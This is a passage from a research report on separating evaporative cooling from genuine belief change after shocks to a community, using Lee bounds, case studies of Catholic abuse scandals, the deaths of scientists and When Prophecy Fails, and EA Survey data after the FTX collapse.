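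The same method applies to beliefs. Suppose a shock hits 100 members of a field but not another 100. A year later, 60 of the exposed members are still in the field, and their mean estimate of AI risk is 30%. Of the unexposed members, 80 remain. Twenty of them put the risk at 5%, 40 at 20% and 20 at 51%, for a mean of 24%, so the raw gap between the two groups is 6 points.

Assume that exposure was as good as random and that it never made anyone stay. All 60 exposed stayers would then have stayed anyway. Among the 80 unexposed stayers, about 60 are of the same type, and the other 20 would have left had the shock hit them. Researchers can't tell which 20, so they try the extremes:

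- If the 20 were the least worried, the other 60 average (40 × 20 + 20 × 51) / 60 = 30.3%. The effect is 30 − 30.3 = −0.3 points.
- If the 20 were the most worried, the other 60 average (20 × 5 + 40 × 20) / 60 = 15%. The effect is 30 − 15 = +15 points.

The true effect on people who stay either way lies somewhere between −0.3 and +15 points. At the lower end, evaporative cooling explains the whole gap and the shock hardly changed anyone's estimate. At the upper end, the shock removed the most worried members and doubled the average estimate of the rest, from 15% to 30%. If the 20 were typical of the 80, the raw gap of 6 points is correct. The data fit all three accounts, so they can't rule out that nobody updated. (These bounds ignore sampling error, which would widen the range further.)

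In general, researchers trim the group with the higher staying rate, and the fraction to trim is

p = (share of unexposed who stay − share of exposed who stay) / share of unexposed who stay

Here that is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25, or 20 of the 80. Lee proves that no narrower bounds are possible with the same data and assumptions.

The width of the bounds depends on the difference between the two groups' exit rates, not on the total number of people who leave. At week 90 of the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet the bounds on the programme's effect on wages were 4.2% and 4.3%. Bounds this close are possible only when nearly equal shares of both groups have jobs. After four years the estimates were less precise, but Lee could still rule out a wage loss of more than 3.7% or a gain of more than 11.2%. Horowitz and Manski's older method, which fills in every missing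 wage with the highest or lowest plausible value, gave a range from about −75% to +80%.

Lee's method therefore gives the narrowest bounds when a shock has little net effect on exit, which is when selection is least likely to be a problem. If a funding collapse drives out a large share of the people it hits, the bounds will usually be wide.

### When the assumptions fail

Either assumption could fail in the AI safety field. If more worried people were more likely to win grants, the exposed people who stayed would have higher estimates even without a shock. Applying the bounds to each person's change in belief, instead of their later estimate, removes differences in starting point. But grant holders may also have been younger and on shorter contracts, and so more likely to leave in any year. The difference in exit rates would then overstate how many people the shock drove out, and researchers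 would trim too many people.

Monotonicity, the assumption that exposure to a shock never makes anyone stay, fails when the shock pushes different people in different directions. In the Job Corps, help with job hunting could have put some people into work while counselling sent others back to school. A funding collapse could also keep some people in the field. Someone who had meant to spend her grant money retraining as a doctor might take a salaried safety job instead, and emergency money for affected researchers might keep others who had been about to quit. The assumption is even less plausible for a striking new AI system, which could persuade a bored researcher that the work is urgent and a colleague that it is hopeless.

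Lee says the assumption is fundamentally untestable with data only on exposure, staying and outcomes. He also describes bounds by Zhang and Rubin that don't require it. Since 20 of the unexposed members left, up to 20 of the 60 exposed stayers might be people who stay only if exposed. As few as 40 people in each group would then stay whether or not they were exposed, so researchers would have to trim both groups of stayers to 40. Suppose the exposed stayers are 20 people at 10%, 20 at 25% and 20 at 55%, which still averages 30%. The highest 40 average 40% and the lowest 40 average 17.5%. Among the unexposed stayers, the highest 40 average 35.5% and the lowest 40 average 12.5%. The effect could then be anything from −18 points (17.5 − 35.5) to +27.5 points (40 − 12.5).

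Even these bounds exist only if the two staying rates add up to more than 100%. If half the unexposed members and 45% of the exposed members remain after several years, there might be no members who would have stayed both with and without the shock, and we could learn nothing about belief change by comparing those who remain.

### Testing for evaporative cooling directly

Earlier records of people's beliefs can remove much of this uncertainty by showing which end of the range is right. Suppose 25 of the 100 people in each group had put the risk below 10% before the shock. In the unexposed group, 20 of these 25 stayed, and they are the 20 who still answer 5%. In the exposed group, all 25 left. Of the other 75 people in each group, 60 stayed. With no excess exit among them, no trimming is needed under Lee's assumptions, and the effect is 30 − 30.3 = −0.3 points.

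With real data, researchers would use a regression. They take everyone who was a member before the shock and record whether each person left:

exit = a + b × exposed + c × prior + d × (exposed × prior)

Exit is 100 for people who left and 0 for people who stayed, exposed is 1 for people exposed to the shock and 0 for everyone else, and prior is a person's risk estimate from before the shock, in percent. The coefficient c measures how exit varies with prior among unexposed people. If c is negative, less worried members are more likely to leave even without exposure to the shock. The coefficient on the product term, d, measures whether exposure changed that pattern. If d is negative, the shock raised exit more among less worried members.

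For example, suppose a = 20, b = 40, c = 0 and d = −0.8. Unexposed members have a 20% chance of leaving whatever they believe. Exposed members have a 56% chance of leaving if they had put the risk at 5%, a 40% chance if they had put it at 25%, and a 20% chance if they had put it at 50%. On balance, then, the shock drove out no one who had put the risk at 50%. If d were positive, the shock would have driven out a larger share of the most worried members, much as lastmistborn expected the most principled effective altruists to be more likely to leave.

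The sign of d can depend on the type of regression. Suppose exposure raises the exit rate from 30% to 45% among the less worried and from 10% to 20% among the more worried. The increase is 15 percentage points for the less worried and 10 for the more worried, so d is negative in the linear regression above. Logistic regression, which researchers often use for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds. The odds of leaving rise by a factor of 1.9 among the less worried and 2.25 among the more worried, so the coefficient on its product term would be positive. Linear regression is the right choice for studying evaporative cooling, because a group's average belief depends on how many people leave.

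A negative d still wouldn't prove that doubt made people leave. Students might have both lower estimates and less secure funding, and they might have left because of the funding. Adding a term for exposure multiplied by career stage would help to check this. The reason people left doesn't matter for the narrower question of whether the shock's exits raised the field's average belief.

### Asking the people who left

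Unlike a patient who has died and has no quality of life to measure, a former alignment researcher still has an opinion about AI that someone can ask about. Lee draws the same distinction between people who drop out of a survey, whose answers can be recovered through more intensive data collection, and people without a job, who have no wage to record.

In the example with two groups of 100, 40 exposed members and 20 unexposed members left. If researchers know nothing about the leavers' beliefs, each leaver could put the risk anywhere from 0 to 100%. The effect of exposure on the average belief of all the original members then lies between −21 and +39 points, a range of 60 points, one for each missing person. Reaching 45 of the 60 leavers would narrow the range to 15 points, about the width of Lee's bounds, without assuming that exposure never makes anyone stay. Reaching all 60 would give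 a single estimate. If the exposed leavers averaged 9% and the unexposed leavers 12%, both original groups would average 21.6%, and exposure would have had no effect on average belief. If the exposed leavers averaged 34%, exposure would have raised the average by 10 points.

Surveying leavers also lets researchers measure how the shock changed the views of everyone it hit, which an outsider is more likely to care about. Researchers still have to make the assumption about exposure, but the leavers' own answers help more than any statistical correction.

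The field has often struggled even to find out who has left. In 2024 MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts. Only 72 of them, or 46%, replied, and 78% of those were still doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were still doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, which analyses a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, leaves the share still in the field after one, two or three years as a question for future research.

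### Which came first, the doubt or the departure?

One questionnaire sent to leavers a year later can't show whether they left because they changed their minds. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 20% in January. A shock comes in March, she resigns in September, and in December she puts the risk at 5%. She may have changed her mind in April and quit because of it. Or she may have quit for lack of money, stopped reading about AI, and come to find the arguments less convincing once her friends no longer repeated them.

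A researcher's departure is evidence about AI only if her doubts began before she left. If her estimate of AI risk fell because she had moved to a different office, the change is mostly evidence about how colleagues influence one another.

A survey in June would help show whether she changed her mind before she resigned. An estimate of 5% by then would mean that she did, and an estimate of 20% would suggest that she changed it later. Even this isn't conclusive, because someone who privately decided in April to leave would have a motive to talk herself out of worrying. Asking her in December what she thought in June is a poor substitute, since people tend to reconstruct their past opinions to fit their present ones.

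Researchers can also use exposure to estimate how leaving affects belief. Suppose they reach all 200 original members and find that the exposed group's estimates average 2 points lower than the unexposed group's. Exposure also caused 20 extra exits per 100 people. If exposure affected belief only by making people leave, those 20 people must account for the whole difference, so leaving lowered their estimates by an average of 2 / 0.2 = 10 points. This is a simple case of what economists call instrumental variables. It depends on Lee's two assumptions and on the exclusion condition, which a shock that also damaged people's trust in the field's leaders would probably violate.

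### Why people leave

Many people may leave without changing their beliefs, so exit should be defined by what people do. In *More empirical data on ‘value drift’*, Todd counts effective altruists as having dropped out when they both stop engaging with the community and stop working on paths it commonly considers high-impact. If membership instead required a high estimate of AI risk, anyone who lowered theirs would leave by definition, and researchers could not separate changes of belief from exits.

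West, in *Retention in EA*, interviewed about 20 people for the Centre for Effective Altruism, nearly two years before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. He chose them because they knew why others leave effective altruism, and most organised local groups. Eleven said that people leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Seven mentioned life events, such as moving or having a child, after which people step back and never return, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. Nine answers fell into a mixed category of cultural fit, personal conflict and disagreement about which causes matter, but only one person named that disagreement.

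These are second-hand reports about effective altruists in general, and they may understate the role of belief because it is easier to tell a group organiser that work has become busy than that their cause is a mistake. Several interviewees also told West that people rarely leave for a single reason. If a questionnaire allows only one answer, someone who left because of both a new baby and a change of belief could report only the baby.

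A more recent survey, run in 2026 by Clearer Thinking, which makes self-improvement tools, asked people about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems, including AI safety, animal welfare and global health. It invited both people still doing this work and people who had stopped. Rodriguez, who interviewed the organisation's founder, Spencer Greenberg, for 80,000 Hours, puts the number of respondents at about 80, while Greenberg said in the interview that between 60 and 110 people had answered each question. About 68% of respondents had trouble switching off from work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of such difficulties.

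The 45% includes some people who had only thought about shorter hours, so it is not an exit rate. The survey was also advertised as being about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had them. Still, a large share had considered leaving or doing less for a reason that doesn't require them to think AI has become safer.

Exits of this kind can still change the field's average. Rodriguez said in the interview that therapists had told her people who take up this work can fall into a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". If the strain is worst for people who expect catastrophe, burnout will remove the most worried members first and the average estimate will fall, the opposite of evaporative cooling. If everyone burns out at the same rate, the exit term in the decomposition will be close to zero. The survey can't show which is happening because its answers were fully anonymous,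 so nobody can link them to respondents' earlier beliefs or to whether they later left.

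## What have shocks to other communities shown about belief and membership?

Shocks have hit other communities that kept better records than the AI safety field. The clearest case is the Catholic Church in the United States, where reports of sexual abuse by priests have come out repeatedly since the mid-1980s. In *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) studied whether a local scandal made Catholics stop going to church, stop believing in God, or both.

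### Leaving church without losing faith

Bottan and Perez-Truglia compiled 3,024 abuse scandals from 1980 to 2010 and recorded where each one happened and when a newspaper first reported it. The abuse had usually taken place decades earlier. Because of this delay, problems in a parish in 1975 are unlikely to explain why attendance there changed just after an article in 2003.

Their method extends difference-in-differences to many places and dates. In simplified form, they estimated

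outcome = a × (scandals in the past 0–3 years) + b × (scandals 4 or more years ago) + c × (scandals in the next 1–2 years) + controls

Here, a is the short-term effect of a scandal and b is the long-term effect. The coefficient c is a placebo test, since a scandal that nobody has heard about yet should have no effect. The controls account for each place's usual level and for changes that happened everywhere in the same year.

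In the long term, each scandal reduced the number of Catholic schools in the zip code where it happened by 0.068, or 5.3% of the average. The placebo estimate was close to zero, and the scandals did not affect schools run by other religions.

To measure belief, Bottan and Perez-Truglia used the General Social Survey, which uses a new sample of Americans each time. They included only respondents who said they were raised Catholic. The survey data included respondents' counties but not their zip codes, so the estimates are scaled to a scandal in a place of 25,000 people. The table gives effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

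| Outcome among people raised Catholic | 0–3 years after a scandal | 4 or more years after |
|---|---|---|
| Still identifies as Catholic | −14.2 (5.3) | −10.4 (5.1) |
| Belongs to another religion | +9.9 (5.5) | +1.1 (3.4) |
| Attends services more than once a month | +7.4 (6.1) | −12.2 (4.7) |
| Prays at least once a day | +6.9 (8.1) | −6.2 (4.8) |
| Believes in God | +5.7 (7.2) | +0.6 (6.7) |
| Believes in an afterlife | −1.5 (7.1) | +1.2 (4.6) |

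In the long term, regular attendance fell by 12.2 points while the two measures of belief hardly changed. Many people seem to have left without changing their minds about God.

The belief estimates are imprecise, however. Bottan and Perez-Truglia say they can rule out a fall in belief as large as the 12.2-point fall in attendance. This is true for belief in an afterlife, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +10 points. But the interval for belief in God runs from about −12.5 to +13.7, which just includes a fall that large. They acknowledge that they can't rule out smaller falls in either belief. They also reduced each answer to believing or not believing, so someone who went from certainty to a faint hope might have counted as a believer both times.

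Asking people how they were raised was essential, because a scandal can change who identifies as Catholic but not who was raised Catholic. Suppose 84 of a town's 100 Catholics believe in God, and a scandal drives out ten who don't. Belief among the remaining 90 rises to 93%, so a survey of current Catholics would make it look as if the scandal had strengthened people's faith, even though belief among the original 100 is still 84%. Bottan and Perez-Truglia's belief estimates combine people who left with people who stayed, so they can't show whether doubters left first.

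The AI safety field has some equivalents of a Catholic upbringing, such as having attended a training programme or held a particular grant. The General Social Survey finds former Catholics by interviewing the general public, but former safety researchers are far too rare to find that way. Someone has to keep a list of them and persuade them to answer, and fewer than half of MATS alumni replied to the programme's survey.

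The effects also changed over time. In the first few years, many people who stopped calling themselves Catholic joined another religion, and regular attendance did not fall. Only later did most of them report no religion. Hungerman, an economist who studied the same scandals, also found spillovers to other religious groups. A researcher who stopped collecting data after three years would have concluded that people were changing churches rather than leaving religion. Similarly, someone who stops calling herself an effective altruist may keep working in AI safety for a while before leaving that too, and a survey one year after a shock would miss her departure from the field.

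### What thousands of local scandals make possible

Bottan and Perez-Truglia's study depends on many separate shocks. When a scandal broke in one town, most other towns had no new scandal that year, so they could serve as a comparison group. An unrelated event that coincided with one scandal was unlikely to coincide with hundreds of others. The effects were also mostly local. Employment at religious organisations fell by 2.6% in the zip code of the scandal, by 1.2% in adjacent zip codes, and not at all in the zip codes beyond those.

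The AI safety field doesn't have many separate local shocks to compare. FTX collapsed once, and members in Berkeley and London read about it on the same websites. Researchers can compare people who held FTX grants with people who didn't, but they can't check whether the same pattern appears after other collapses like it.

Even with thousands of scandals, difference-in-differences misses any effect that all places share. A *Boston Globe* story in January 2002 about a priest with a long record of abuse set off a wave of accusations across the country. If the national coverage weakened the faith of Catholics everywhere, the estimates measure only what a local scandal added.

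The weakest assumption is that places with and without a scandal would otherwise have followed parallel trends. For schools, the placebo test supports this well. The survey data support it less well. In the two years before a scandal, people raised Catholic in the affected places were an estimated 12.9 points more likely to believe in God than the model predicted. The standard error is 9.4, so this could easily be chance, but a test this imprecise would also miss a fairly large difference in trends.

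Bottan and Perez-Truglia also used the scandals to estimate how leaving church affects charitable giving. Religious participation in a zip code fell by about 3% per scandal and donations by 1.3%, so donations fell by 0.43% for each 1% fall in participation. Their preferred explanation is that churchgoers give partly because other churchgoers ask them to, so people who leave may give less even if they still care as much about the poor.

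That calculation needs the exclusion condition. If the scandals made people angry and the anger made them less generous, researchers would wrongly attribute the drop in generosity to leaving church. Bottan and Perez-Truglia therefore looked at other public-spirited acts that anger might have discouraged, including voting and returning census forms, and found effects close to zero. Researchers studying AI safety could do a similar check after a funding scandal by testing whether members also did less for causes unconnected with the funder, as they might if they had become generally disillusioned.

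Their result applies to people whose attendance depended on whether there was a scandal, and they warn that such people are probably not typical churchgoers. They also caution against extending it to other denominations, or to people who leave in childhood, when beliefs may be easier to change. There is even less reason to extend it to AI safety, because a belief about God acquired in childhood may survive leaving church more easily than an estimate of AI risk formed at 25 from papers and conversations with colleagues.

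### Entry after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, and seldom because they are convinced. In this report's terms, he thought science changes more through selection than through updating. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested part of this idea by studying what happened to fields of life science after an eminent researcher died early.

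In an earlier version of the study, which covered 452 such deaths, Azoulay and colleagues found that the dead scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles in the affected fields, while the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. These additional articles were more likely to come from newcomers to the field and to be highly cited. The published version adds that the newcomers drew on a different body of earlier research.

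A star scientist's death could change how much of a field's published work supports her theory without any scientist changing their mind. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field publishes 100 articles a year, 20 by the star's collaborators, who all favour her theory, and 80 by people who all reject it. After her death, everyone keeps their views, but the collaborators publish 12 articles a year and the others publish 8.6% more, or about 87. The share of articles supporting her theory falls from 20% to 12%.

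Azoulay and colleagues measured publications, which are a poor guide to what scientists believe. After a star scientist dies, a collaborator may stop publishing because she has lost a co-author or funding. An outsider may have rejected the star's theory for years without saying so. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while she is alive. If so, a leader's death can change what scientists are willing to publish as well as who enters the field. A survey of AI safety researchers after a shock to a powerful funder or leader could have the same problem, because people might have become more willing to voice doubts they already had.

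The study by Azoulay and colleagues works because early deaths are numerous and mostly have little to do with whether a field is thriving. The exclusion condition, that a death affects the field through only one channel, is harder to satisfy. An eminent scientist's death removes her research, her influence over what others can publish, and possibly her help in winning grants, all at once. The study found that outsiders faced intellectual, social and financial barriers and entered mainly where the field was less hostile to their ideas, so no single channel is likely to explain the whole effect.

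AI safety resembles these other communities most closely in its publication records. Papers and forum posts have dates and authors, so researchers could count how many people started or stopped writing about AI risk after a shock. They could also compare the newcomers' arguments and references with those of established authors. The counts would miss people whose work is never published, such as many policy staff and grantmakers. The field has also had only a handful of major shocks, so their effects would be hard to distinguish from its general growth.

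### The UFO group that was supposed to believe more

Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter's *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) studies one group and one shock. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens were sending her messages and had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

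No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. Her followers, who had been turning most reporters away, now contacted the press themselves. The psychologists took this as evidence that the failure had made the believers more committed. In their theory, people who have invested heavily in a belief and have the support of fellow believers will try to win converts when events prove them wrong, because each convert makes the belief easier to hold.

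This is a before-and-after comparison without a comparison group, so its conclusion depends on how much the group recruited before the flood was due. Kelly's archival research found that the group was already recruiting by then and that the book left out much of the evidence. Martin's most important follower, Charles Laughead, published the prophecy in a UFO magazine that September and promised a book of her teachings. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

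The book also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a salesman of cemetery plots came to the house, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December, after the aliens had failed to appear when expected, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. Kelly points out that the psychologists took the first visit as a sign that the group did little recruiting and the second as an example of its recruiting technique.

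### Observers who became part of the shock

The psychologists didn't control whether a flood came, but Kelly found that they greatly influenced how the group reacted. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. One paid observer invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

Riecken's influence was greatest on the night itself. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked him for help. Laughead replied with a long speech about how much he had given up and why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message explaining why there had been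 no flood. Riecken thought the speech he had prompted from Laughead confirmed the theory.

According to the theory, belief survives when believers support one another, and the observers supplied some of that support. Nobody can know how the group would have behaved without the observers. Interviewing AI safety researchers during a crisis raises a much milder version of this problem, because asking a member to explain why she still thinks AI is dangerous may strengthen the belief the interviewer is trying to measure.

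The book's own figures are also consistent with selection. Of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, only eight were heavily committed. Seven had some doubts, and the other 18 could "hardly be called members". If everyone except the eight had left, the share of heavily committed people would have risen from 24% to 100% without anyone's conviction changing. The book describes several people who left the gatherings as the deadlines passed. Yet Kelly notes that a year later, Festinger wrote that a group of 25 to 30 had believed completely in the messages. That account leaves out the differences in prior belief needed to test for evaporative cooling.

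### How far does the challenge go?

Kelly's evidence about the group's recruiting and the observers' conduct is strong, since much of it comes from the psychologists' own notes. His claim that members quickly stopped believing is weaker. He accepts that they acted as if they believed the new message for up to several days, and he found no record that Charles or Lillian Laughead ever formally recanted. He infers that the Laugheads gave up the prophecy mainly because neither their later writings nor magazine coverage of them ever promoted it.

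Some of the statements Kelly treats as backing down are also ambiguous. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. These remarks could equally be attempts to rescue the prophecy by giving it a new meaning, much as cognitive dissonance theory predicts.

The answer also depends on which belief one measures. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in aliens and psychic messages for years. Kelly argues that this doesn't count as continued belief in the prophecy, because the psychologists had judged older movements by a narrower test. They treated the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, as wrong about the date and not about Christianity. A survey of the AI safety field needs to make the same distinction, since a member can give up a forecast of when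 dangerous AI will arrive and still expect it to arrive.

Replies to Kelly have mostly defended the theory rather than the book's account of the group. Ryan Whalen wrote in *Alarm Bells Went Off* (The Debrief, quoted by the blogger SocraticGadfly, 2025) that Kelly had exposed many ethical breaches but that not everyone thought he had overturned the original research. Harmon-Jones argued, in a column responding to a *New Yorker* article on the controversy, that critics were ignoring thousands of later experiments on cognitive dissonance. He added that the 1956 book had set out five conditions for belief to intensify and had never claimed that belief always intensifies.

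This is a reasonable defence of cognitive dissonance as a theory about individuals, but it does little to support the claim that groups believe more strongly after a failed prophecy. An experiment in which people justify a hard choice they have just made can't show who would leave a movement after a public humiliation.

Studies of other groups are better evidence on that question, and those Kelly cites mostly contradict the book. A Pentecostal group in a 1962 paper kept its faith after the catastrophe it predicted did not happen, but did not recruit more. A Baha'i group in a 1983 paper lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. These case studies lack the comparison groups that Bottan and Perez-Truglia had, but they don't rely on one small group full of observers, as the psychologists did.

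Survivorship bias can still make reviews of such cases misleading. In an influential 1985 review, the scholar of religion J. Gordon Melton argued that testing times tend to strengthen religious groups. When Kelly checked the five groups Melton had cited as survivors, he found that two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many of its members, and the fate of another could not be verified. Comparisons of AI safety organisations before and after a shock should start from a list made beforehand, so that they include the ones that closed.

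Kelly could test the book's account because letters, magazines and the observers' notes had survived for seventy years. The AI safety field has a much larger written record, including dated forum posts with people's estimates of risk. But people who post their estimates may differ from those who don't, and people who leave the field may stop posting. The record is therefore likely to be thinnest after people leave, which is when researchers would most need to know whether they had changed their minds.

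## What did the FTX collapse change, and for whom?

News of FTX's troubles emerged over about ten days in early November 2022, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. Two days later, Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), wrote that he thought FTX had very likely committed fraud.

When FTX collapsed, people lost grants that its charity had promised them, and the scandal affected everyone associated with effective altruism. Surveys taken afterwards show reasonably well how people reacted to the scandal, but they provide very little information about those who lost their funding.

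### The money

Most of FTX's funding for AI safety went through the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion (Fortune, 2022). *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) lists 262 grants and investments made by late June, worth about $132 million, of which 76 were for AI, worth $20 million. Judging by the fund's public database, the AI total had reached about $32 million by August. By the start of September, the fund had committed over $210 million across all areas, including more than $50 million promised by "regrantors", outsiders with budgets to award grants on its behalf (ChainCatcher, 2022).

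AI received 15% of the money in June but 29% of the grants, because many of the AI grants were small. Regrantors had made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Their awards included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety, and others supported people changing careers. A grant that was small for the fund could be a recipient's whole income. But students with grants for the summer of 2022 had probably spent the money by November, so having held an FTX grant is only a rough measure of exposure to the collapse.

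The fund's team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted by Fortune, they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". It is unclear how much remained unpaid. A press figure of $90 million might be the amount the fund had paid out or an earlier total of its promises. If it was the amount paid out, more than half of the promised money remained unpaid. Some people who had already received their money also lost it, because many grants from the three months before the bankruptcy had to be returned.

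The collapse also affected members whom FTX had never funded. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but Karnofsky announced a pause in most of its new "longtermist" commitments, which are grants intended to improve humanity's long-run future, including those on AI risk. With more projects competing for its money, Open Philanthropy would have to reject more of them. The pause lasted until about the end of December. To set a new standard, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, together with some made by funders associated with FTX. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, estimated that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own spending in that period would have met the new standard.

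FTX was only one reason for the higher standard. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mainly because the stock market fell. Its total giving nevertheless rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, and Berger (2024) reports in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it then exceeded $750 million. Those totals include global health and animal welfare, but Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or grow as well. The loss may therefore have been fairly brief for the field as a whole, even if it ended some people's careers in AI safety.

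Affected grant holders could apply to other funders for replacement money. Open Philanthropy said it would judge their applications by the same standard as everyone else's, with some allowance for the benefits of stability, and warned that a sizeable fraction might be rejected. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grant holders move to other work, a figure that excludes its grants to organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, doubled the budgets for its rapid grants. Only charities and projects hosted by charities could receive those grants, so independent researchers had fewer sources of replacement money than organisations did.

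### The survey that was already running

The research organisation Rethink Priorities was collecting responses to the EA Survey, its annual survey of effective altruists, when FTX collapsed. The survey therefore allows the before-and-after comparison that Muñoz and colleagues described, but for effective altruists rather than the AI safety field specifically.

According to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 3,567 people completed the main survey. An extra section on FTX, added in December, drew 1,012 of them, and another 300 people answered the same questions through a separate link, for a total of 1,312. (ChatGPT had come out by then, which matters less for questions about FTX than for questions about AI.)

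Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10. The mean was 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 across the whole 2022 survey, but 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. The 7.16 includes those late answers, so the difference between early and late respondents was larger than 0.21. At least 28% of respondents answered late, since 1,012 of the 3,567 completed the FTX section. If only those 1,012 answered late, early respondents averaged about 7.24, or 0.29 more than late respondents. If half of all respondents answered late, the difference was 0.42.

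In the FTX section, people also recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November, and on average they rated their current satisfaction 0.54 points lower. That drop is larger than the comparison of early and late respondents suggests, but there is some reason to distrust the memories. When the researchers surveyed people again a year later, respondents recalled their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9, although their answers at the time had averaged 7.4.

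Part of the drop in satisfaction between early and late respondents could be due to differences in how engaged they were. Highly engaged effective altruists tend to fill in the survey earlier, and they are more satisfied, averaging 7.40 in 2022 against 6.84 for the less engaged. So average satisfaction would have fallen as the survey went on even if the collapse had changed nobody's opinion.

This effect is probably too small to explain the whole drop. The two engagement groups differ by 0.56 points, so if the share of highly engaged people were 20 percentage points lower among late respondents, the average would fall by 0.11. A fall of 0.29 would require a difference of 52 percentage points. Rethink Priorities also plotted satisfaction over time for each level of engagement, and satisfaction fell at every level.

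A commenter thought he saw a slight decline in satisfaction even before the collapse. Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities replied that there was none in the answers given before 9 November, and that later answers had pulled the fitted curve down. He was more worried that the crisis had moved a particular group of people to take the survey to express their dissatisfaction. Splitting respondents by engagement can't rule that out, because an angry newcomer and a contented one might both count as slightly engaged. Still, the drop in ratings, people's recollections and their explicit complaints about FTX together support the conclusion that the collapse made effective altruists less satisfied.

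### What people lost faith in

The collapse mostly damaged trust in institutions. In the survey's FTX section, 58% of respondents agreed that the crisis had given them concerns about organisations that run or fund the movement, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy. The figure was 55% for the community and its norms, and 48% for the leaders of those organisations. Only 25% had concerns about the principles or philosophy of effective altruism, while 66% said they did not.

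Separately, 31% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. Finding out whether any of them also lowered their estimates of AI risk would require a survey that asked about both trust and AI risk, before and after the collapse.

More engaged respondents were more worried than others about the movement's organisations and leaders, but less worried about its principles. This lends some support to lastmistborn's view of who would be most appalled. The highly engaged had been more satisfied than the moderately engaged a year earlier, but by the end of 2023 the difference had almost disappeared. If dissatisfaction leads people to leave, the movement may have been at risk of losing some of its most committed members as well as its doubters.

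### A year later

The same researchers surveyed the community again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and 398 people took part. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down 0.22 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.41) from 6.99 after the collapse in 2022. This 6.99 comes from a slightly different calculation from the one that gave 6.95. Among respondents whose answers could be matched across the two surveys, satisfaction fell by 0.41 points (interval 0.01 to 0.86).

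If individuals became 0.41 points less satisfied while the average fell by only 0.22, a change in membership must have raised the average by 0.19. Dissatisfied people leaving (evaporative cooling) could explain the difference, but these figures alone don't establish that they left.

The data are too imprecise to show whether the change in membership raised or lowered the average. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, and the difference of 0.19 would have a margin of error of about 0.46 if the estimates were independent. They aren't quite independent, because matched respondents are in both.

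The matched respondents were also already about 0.4 points more satisfied than the average respondent after the collapse. The 7.4 mentioned earlier must be their average, because it comes from comparing people's recorded answers in 2022 with their later recollections, and only people in both surveys can have given both. Its interval of 7.1 to 7.8 suggests a group of roughly 90 people. The decomposition from the first section, with these people as the stayers, gives the following result.

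| Part of the change | Contribution to average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Matched respondents changed their ratings | −0.41 |
| People who answered only in 2022 dropped out | +0.41 |
| People who answered only in 2023 came in | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.22 |

The +0.41 may not show that less satisfied people leave effective altruism, because "dropping out" in this table means not answering a second questionnaire, or answering it without being matched. Thousands of people took the 2022 survey and only 398 took the follow-up, and most of the others had surely not left the movement in the meantime. The researchers emailed people who had agreed to hear about further surveys, and expected them to be somewhat more satisfied than average. People who came through the email were indeed more satisfied than those who came through other routes, mainly the EA Forum. The recruitment method could therefore have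 produced both the +0.41 and the −0.22, even if nobody joined or left the movement.

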